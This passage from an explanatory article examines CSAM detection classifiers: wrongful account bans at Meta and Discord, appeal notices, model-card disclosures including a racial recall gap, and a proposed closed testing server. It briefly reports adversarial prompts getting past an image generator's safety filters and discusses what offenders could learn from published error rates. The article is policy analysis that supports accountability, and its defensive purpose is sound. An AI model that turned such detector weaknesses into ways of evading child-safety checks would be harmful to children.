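The recent cases are not all about children. Constantin reports that Meta accused Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business from Portugal, of fraud. Meta rejected her appeal after a week and told her she could not request another review. As an EU user, she could still have gone to an out-of-court body. SmarterArticles reports that Meta told Jasmine Ault of Toronto only that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules", then told her within minutes of her appeal that the case was closed. Nobody outside Meta knows what she was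 supposed to have done, so her case can't count as a child-safety error.

Hackers seized the accounts of the community group Athenia Rodney runs, and Meta deleted the accounts over alleged child exploitation material. If the hackers posted such material, the classifier may have labelled the images correctly, and no explanation of its score would have cleared her. She needed someone to examine the login records. She sent identity documents and contacted Meta staff, but nothing worked until the New York Times intervened. Meta says its older tools were responsible for all five bans the newspaper asked about, including hers and Hanson's. That may be a fair defence of the new classifier, but it doesn't excuse how Meta handled the appeals.

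### Discord's chessboards

In July 2026 the chat service Discord admitted that a bug had wrongly banned thousands of people. Its systems, which compare uploads with known harmful material, had falsely matched harmless images, including chessboards and Minecraft screenshots. Discord had meant to pause uploads while a person reviewed each match, but the bug banned the account and kept it banned even after reviewers had cleared it (GMX, *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts*, 2026).

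Discord's support team counted about 8,200 accounts banned since May and another 200 in one weekend, while its chief technology officer put the larger figure at about 8,000. Discord said it had restored them all, but Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) reports that a note added by X users disputed this. Discord didn't say what kind of harmful material was involved, so these bans should not be described as accusations of child abuse.

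Telling someone that their chessboard resembled a known harmful image would have made the matching error obvious, but it would not have lifted the ban, because Discord's reviewers had already spotted the error. Users needed to know the result of the review. They could have quoted a notice reading "A reviewer cleared this image on 3 June" to the support team. Discord could also have searched daily for accounts that reviewers had cleared but that remained banned, which requires no understanding of the matching system. It published an explanation only after a week of complaints.

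### What a platform has to hold back

A full explanation could help a guilty user destroy evidence or pressure a child. Closing the account already alerts a suspect, so naming the rule adds little risk. Quoting the messages is riskier, especially if they reveal that the child or a parent reported the conversation. In a grooming case, the platform could name the rule and the general behaviour at once, then send the details when the police agree that it is safe. It should set a date to review the delay, because an investigation can end without anyone telling the platform. Mark learned about the investigation into him from a letter ten months after the search.

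The platform also can't send suspected CSAM back to the user as evidence. It can usually describe the file without showing it. A notice to someone in Mark's position might read:

> We've closed your account because of a photo your phone backed up at 9:14 pm on Friday. Software flagged it, and a reviewer decided it breaks our rule against sexual images of children. We can't show you the photo, and we may have to report it to the authorities. If you took it for a doctor, or if someone else used your account, please tell us and send any proof you have. A different reviewer will reply within three days and can restore your account.

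This would not help with a mistaken hash match if the user can't tell why the photo resembled a verified image. An out-of-court body may also be unable to help, because it can't lawfully receive the material. These bodies often rule for the user when the content is missing, which would be dangerous when the content may show a child being abused. A hotline that can lawfully view such images could check disputed cases and send the body only its conclusion.

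Even a successful appeal doesn't undo all of the harm. In the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*, people whom Meta had wrongly accused described lost sleep and isolation, and one feared that the police would "knock on the door". WSB-TV's *2 moms say Meta wrongly shut down their Facebook, Instagram* describes an Atlanta mother whose teenage daughter also lost her accounts. Errors can also enter official statistics. NCMEC's count of more than 4,260 potential new child victims in 2021 included the sons of both fathers in the Google cases.

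A platform that reverses a decision should restore the user's account and any linked accounts, tell the user plainly that it was wrong, and send a correction to everyone who received its report. It should also record the cleared item so that it doesn't lead to another ban.

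## Publishing how well a classifier works without helping offenders

A successful appeal corrects one mistake, but it doesn't show how many others the classifier makes. To show that, a company has to publish evidence about the whole system, including what happens after a flag. With that evidence, the company can be held accountable even for an opaque model. Similarly, regulators approve some medicines without fully understanding how they work, because trials have shown what effects the drugs have and on whom.

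The usual format for such evidence is a model card, a short public document that describes a model's intended use, training data, measured performance and limits. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, now hosts more than two million models, most with some documentation of this kind. In April 2026, François and colleagues, including Mitchell, pointed out that the field of child safety had not adopted the practice.

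### Why vendors publish so little

François and colleagues mainly blame a lack of competition. Developers who can choose among hundreds of general models tend to pass over those whose performance they can't judge, so model makers gain by documenting performance. But a platform that wants to find new CSAM has fewer than five commercial classifiers to choose from. When platforms disclose which outside classifier they use, it is nearly always Thorn's Safer or Google's Content Safety API. Microsoft's PhotoDNA dominates hash matching, and there are even fewer products for detecting grooming. Switching is also expensive, so a vendor loses few customers by not publishing how well its product works.

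The law on possession also protects vendors, because rivals and academics cannot build a test set and publish embarrassing results. The first vendor to publish would expose its weaknesses while its competitors' stayed hidden, a problem François and colleagues call a tragedy of first movers. Rodriguez and colleagues add that companies fear liability, and a vendor that never measures a weakness has nothing to disclose in court.

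Buyers are worse off when developers don't publish details about their classifiers. François and colleagues report that organisations routinely give up on child-safety tools because they can't evaluate them or work out how to integrate them. A team that knew its classifier was weak on AI-generated images could send more of those images to reviewers. A team buying a grooming detector would want to know whether the vendor trained it on real offenders' conversations or artificial ones, and in which languages.

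François and colleagues also say that a lack of technical transparency has halted child-safety programmes in the EU, but this is only part of the explanation. The first temporary scanning law lapsed in April 2026 after Parliament and the member states disagreed about whose messages companies could scan, and better error rates would not have settled that disagreement.

### OpenAI's model card

OpenAI released its own image classifier on 16 November 2026 and published a model card for it the same day. ROOST calls the card the first for a CSAM classifier. That claim is safer if limited to image classifiers, because urtho's *Qwen3-CSAM-Guard-0.6b-v1* documents a small text model that flags requests to generate CSAM.

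The classifier scores how likely an image is to be CSAM and separately indicates whether the material may be AI-generated. NCMEC helped design, train and test it. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, OpenAI describes the model's architecture and intended use, defines its categories and gives basic details of the data.

OpenAI's *CSAM Image Classifier Model Card* (2026) also has a section on deduplication. This matters because abuse images circulate for years in cropped and compressed copies, so the same picture can easily end up in both the training and the test data. Another section covers how OpenAI selected the version it launched. When a developer tries many versions on one test set and publishes the best score, part of that score is luck, so a final test should use images that played no part in the selection.

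OpenAI tested the classifier offline, on a fixed set of labelled images, and online, on images that people had uploaded to ChatGPT. An offline test can measure recall because every image has a label. An online test has a realistic base rate but can't count the abusive images that every tool missed.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's main estimate from the online test, that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Flagged images were also about twice as likely to contain abuse, which follows from the first estimate. If correct flags stay constant while total flags fall to 52% of their old number, precision rises by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.52, or about 1.9.

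The old tool's precision in this test can't have been much above 52%, or the new precision would exceed 100%. Below that limit, the 48% could describe very different improvements.

| Old precision | New precision | False alarms per 100 old flags, before | False alarms per 100 old flags, after | Fall in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 95 | 47 | 51% |
| 25% | 48% | 75 | 27 | 64% |
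| 50% | 96% | 50 | 2 | 96% |

Reviewers would still spend nine-tenths of their time on harmless pictures in the top row, but would see hardly any in the bottom row. A company deciding how many reviewers to hire therefore needs to know the precision as well as the improvement, and should measure precision on its own service. AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026) notes that results from ChatGPT uploads may not carry over to other services.

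The existing tool may have been Thorn's, since OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes using Thorn's classifier on uploaded content. If so, the comparison is rare public evidence of how well that classifier works, but it is weak evidence against Thorn because the result depends on the threshold OpenAI chose for each classifier.

Three companies also tried the classifier before its release. Newsroom America gives one result from each.

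| Company | Result | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM | Precision at a high threshold | How much CSAM received a lower score |
| invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How often the company acted | Whether the other cases were false alarms |
| SafetyKit | The classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children | Recall for one type of material | How many harmless drawings it flagged |

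The 72% and 25% figures are not directly comparable, because fal counted only high-confidence flags, and a company may confirm that an image breaks its rules but decide against a ban. Some of the remaining 28% at fal could also have been CSAM that was already known.

### Which children the classifier misses

In the card's most troubling result, Rodriguez and colleagues report that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the CSAM images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed about 38.7% of the images tagged as showing Black children, 2.5 to 4 times the share it missed in any other group.

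A single recall figure could easily have hidden this. If 5% of the test images were tagged Black and recall on the rest was 88%, overall recall would be 86.7%, only about one point lower than without the disparity. (The 5% and the 88% are invented.)

Each figure's reliability also depends on the number of images behind it. With 100 images tagged Black, the margin of error on 61.3% would be about 10 points either way, too small to explain a gap of 23 points or more. With 30 images, the margin would be about 17 points, and the size of the gap would be much less certain.

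The gap might exist because the training data contains too few images of Black children, or because the images tagged Black differ in age, lighting or type of abuse. Rodriguez and colleagues caution that American racial categories do not measure physical appearance. They also note that OpenAI depends on data from other organisations, and that a classifier trained on Britain's police database of abuse images would probably perform differently. Lowering the threshold would catch more images of Black children but would also raise more false alarms for everyone.

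In their response of 24 November, Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for disclosing the disparity and say it should now investigate the causes and demonstrate improvement. They expect similar disparities in other vendors' classifiers, because researchers have found them in text moderation and image filtering, but nobody can compare the classifiers unless other vendors publish model cards too. François and Mitchell, who signed both articles, had campaigned for model cards. François is also the founding president of ROOST, whose review tool supported the new classifier at launch. They therefore had reasons to welcome the card, but their criticism of the racial gap doesn't depend on those reasons.

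Outsiders can use the card to check whether OpenAI's figures agree with one another, and customers can compare them with results on their own services. Neither can rerun the offline test, so readers must trust results produced by the developer and the organisation that helped build the classifier. ROOST reports that OpenAI calls for shared, independent tests. OpenAI has not tested the classifier on video.

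### Less detailed disclosures

OpenAI has published much less about the general moderation model that it offers free to developers. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) came out in June 2026, but its tests date from the model's release in September 2024. The main results are areas under the precision-recall curve, one for each category:

| Category | Area |
|---|---|
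| Sexual content involving minors | 0.872 |
| Self-harm | 0.841 |
| Intent to self-harm | 0.826 |
| Instructions for self-harm | 0.673 |

A tester draws a precision-recall curve by lowering the threshold in steps and plotting precision against recall at each one. The area under the curve summarises performance across all thresholds. Suppose a classifier ranks five messages from highest to lowest score, and only the first and third are harmful. When the threshold is just low enough to catch the first, precision is 100%. When it is just low enough to catch both, two of three flags are correct, so precision is 67%. The area, calculated as the average of these two figures, is 0.83. A perfect ranking would score 1, and random scores would produce an area close to the base rate.

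If ten similar harmless messages replaced each harmless one, the classifier would have to flag 12 messages to catch both harmful ones. Precision at that point would be 17%, and the area would fall to 0.58 although the classifier had not changed. The figure of 0.872 therefore means little without the share of harmful messages in the test, which OpenAI doesn't give. A developer also can't tell from the area how well the model performs at OpenAI's threshold, because OpenAI keeps the threshold secret.

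All the areas are for text, although the model also accepts images for six of the 13 categories. OpenAI acknowledges that the model may be biased against some groups but gives no results by group. It also reports better accuracy across 40 languages but gives no figures. Its summary of the data sources lists public information and information from partners, users and trainers. OpenAI used almost identical wording for two other models, and Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scored that wording zero for explaining how the company acquired its data.

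Outsiders can fill some of these gaps because any developer can send text to the general model. Yu and colleagues did this and found that the model missed almost all the risky exchanges in their test. A CSAM classifier is far harder to test independently, so its developer has a stronger duty to publish results.

Good disclosure also lets readers judge a system by more than a flattering summary. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports how an image generator and its safety filters handled prompts designed to break the rules. One filter checks the prompt and another checks the image.

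| Mode | Generated images that broke the rules | Caught by at least one filter | Missed | Safe outcomes overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 685 of 3,112 | 96.1% | 3.9% | 99.1% |
| Thinking | 464 of 6,944 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 99.2% |

OpenAI's full figures show that the filters missed three times as large a share of the bad images in thinking mode as in the other mode. The two modes look equally safe in the last column only because the generator produced fewer bad images in thinking mode. The figures combine all kinds of violation, so a reader can't tell how well the filters protect children in particular. They also depend on an AI grader's decisions about which images broke the rules.

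Other companies mostly describe what their tools do. Thorn advertises that its classifier can detect suspected new CSAM in images and video. Google's Content Safety API gives each item a review priority. Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* says that the video-generation company checks uploads against databases of known CSAM and runs a classifier for new material. These descriptions help users understand why a company might flag a picture, but users can't tell from them whether the classifier misses 5% of abuse images or half.

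### Whether disclosure helps offenders

The main objection to publishing more is that offenders could use the information to avoid detection. François and colleagues reply that computer security experts have largely rejected "security through obscurity", which means relying solely on secrecy. Offenders find weaknesses anyway, so a platform should have several layers of defence and be able to withstand the failure of any one.

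Computer security is a useful but imperfect comparison. A software company can often fix a flaw within days and publish the details afterwards. A classifier's weakness may last for months while its developer collects better data, and retraining may only reduce it. Small platforms may also have no other defence. Keeping some details secret is consistent with the argument against relying solely on secrecy.

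A more practical test is whether publishing a fact would help someone alter a picture or message to escape detection. An exact list of phrases that trigger a grooming classifier would help, but an overall recall of 90% would not, because it doesn't reveal which images the classifier misses. If misses were independent, someone who uploaded five abusive images would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of escaping detection every time. The true chance would be higher because pictures of one scene resemble each other, so misses tend to cluster, but the offender still couldn't tell which images would pass.

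The racial gap is a harder case, because publishing it reveals which images the classifier is more likely to miss. But even at 61.3% recall, the chance of it missing all five images would be under 1% if misses were independent. Publishing the gap lets customers add other checks and puts pressure on OpenAI to close it. Keeping it secret would leave Black children with the same weaker protection and fewer people trying to improve it. The benefit of publishing seems clearly greater than the risk here.

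How much secrecy achieves also depends on who can test the classifier. If anyone can download a model, offenders can look for its weaknesses in private, so hiding its error rates mostly keeps them from honest users. *ncii guard v02*, the model card for a filter on requests for intimate images made without consent, reports that one in six such requests gets through. It also notes that the test had only 70 positive examples, so each missed example lowers recall by 1.4 points.

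OpenAI's CSAM classifier is available only to approved organisations, which makes secrecy about its narrow weaknesses more effective. Offenders can still test a platform by uploading material, but each attempt risks a ban and a report to the police. Publishing the classifier would let them experiment on a private copy without that risk, which is a good reason to withhold the classifier but not its recall or false positive rate.

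### What to publish and what to hold back

A vendor or platform could divide its information as follows.

| Who should have it | Information | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Purpose, category definitions, sources of training data, date of each test | Helps people judge whether the classifier suits its use |
| Everyone | Recall and false positive rates by harm, age, group, language and type of media, with the number of examples | Reveals unequal protection without showing how to alter an item |
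| Everyone | Untested uses, numbers of flags, results of human review and appeals | Shows what happens after the classifier produces a score |
| Vetted customers and auditors | Full precision-recall curves, advice on thresholds, narrow weaknesses, changes between versions | Helps them set up the classifier and add other checks |
| Auditors and regulators | A platform's live thresholds and records of individual decisions | Lets them check that practice matches the published account |
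| Only staff who need it | Abuse images, copies of a CSAM classifier, trigger phrases, known methods of evasion, details of investigations | Could harm victims or directly help offenders |

Some information can move to a more public level over time. A vendor might tell its customers about a narrow weakness immediately, then publish it once an update has largely fixed the problem. The vendor should set a deadline for publication, because otherwise an unfinished fix could justify permanent secrecy. A weakness that affects a whole group of children should be public from the start.

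Vetting can also exclude independent researchers. ROOST explains that an organisation must be able to review flagged content and report it to NCMEC before it can use OpenAI's classifier. This is a sensible condition for a platform, but a university researcher who runs no online service would struggle to meet it. If only customers can test a classifier, the people best placed to criticise it may also depend on it. Vendors should therefore give independent auditors a separate way to get access.

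An audit should cover the platform's actions as well as the classifier's performance. An auditor who followed a sample of cleared cases to the end would have found the bug that kept cleared Discord accounts banned, which a test of Discord's matching software alone would have missed.

### How a closed test server would work

François and colleagues propose that a trusted body, such as NCMEC or the Internet Watch Foundation, run a closed server on which vendors can test their classifiers without seeing the images. A test could work like this:

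1. The trusted body assembles verified abuse images and harmless ones, including difficult cases such as family beach photographs. Specialists label them, and no vendor may train on them.
2. The vendor supplies its classifier as a sealed program, along with the threshold it recommends to customers.
3. The server, disconnected from the internet, runs the program and compares its scores with the labels.
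4. The vendor receives only totals, such as recall on AI-generated images at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The body withholds results for groups so small that they might reveal something about individual images.
5. The body publishes the main results in a standard format, with the date and version of the classifier.

The "blind" training that Winder and colleagues described, in which police run a vendor's program on images the vendor never sees, suggests that this is technically feasible. Using the same false positive rate for every classifier would also make the results comparable, which separate model cards can't guarantee.

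OpenAI has said that US law prohibits testing AI models with CSAM, even simulated CSAM, and it has supported a New York bill to protect responsible detection work. A server in one country might also use labels that don't fit another country's law on drawings or on the age of the person shown.

The harmless images are also a problem. To measure very low false positive rates reliably, the body might need a million suitable pictures, many of children, and a lawful reason to keep them.

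Vendors could also gradually fit their classifiers to the test. Suppose a vendor submits 20 versions, each with a true recall of 85%, and the test has 400 abusive images. If the versions' errors were independent, the best would score about 88% by luck. The body should limit the number of attempts and publish the result of a version the vendor chose in advance.

The test set would need regular updates, too. The IWF (2026) found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025, so a classifier that did well on a 2025 test set might miss much of what offenders now produce. Each update makes new results harder to compare with old ones, unless the body keeps part of the earlier set.

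Keeping the tests independent may be the most awkward problem, because few organisations can lawfully hold the images. NCMEC would be an obvious host, but it helped OpenAI to train and test its classifier. NCMEC would need to keep the shared test images away from that work and let outsiders check the separation. ROOST could help to design the tests, although it also works with vendors. It has begun its own research, led by Rebecca Portnoff, into the accuracy of CSAM detection tools.

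Vendors with poor results have little reason to volunteer for testing, so a regulator may have to make it a condition of use. In Britain, tests on a closed server could show whether CSAM detection technology is accurate enough for Ofcom to order a company to use it.
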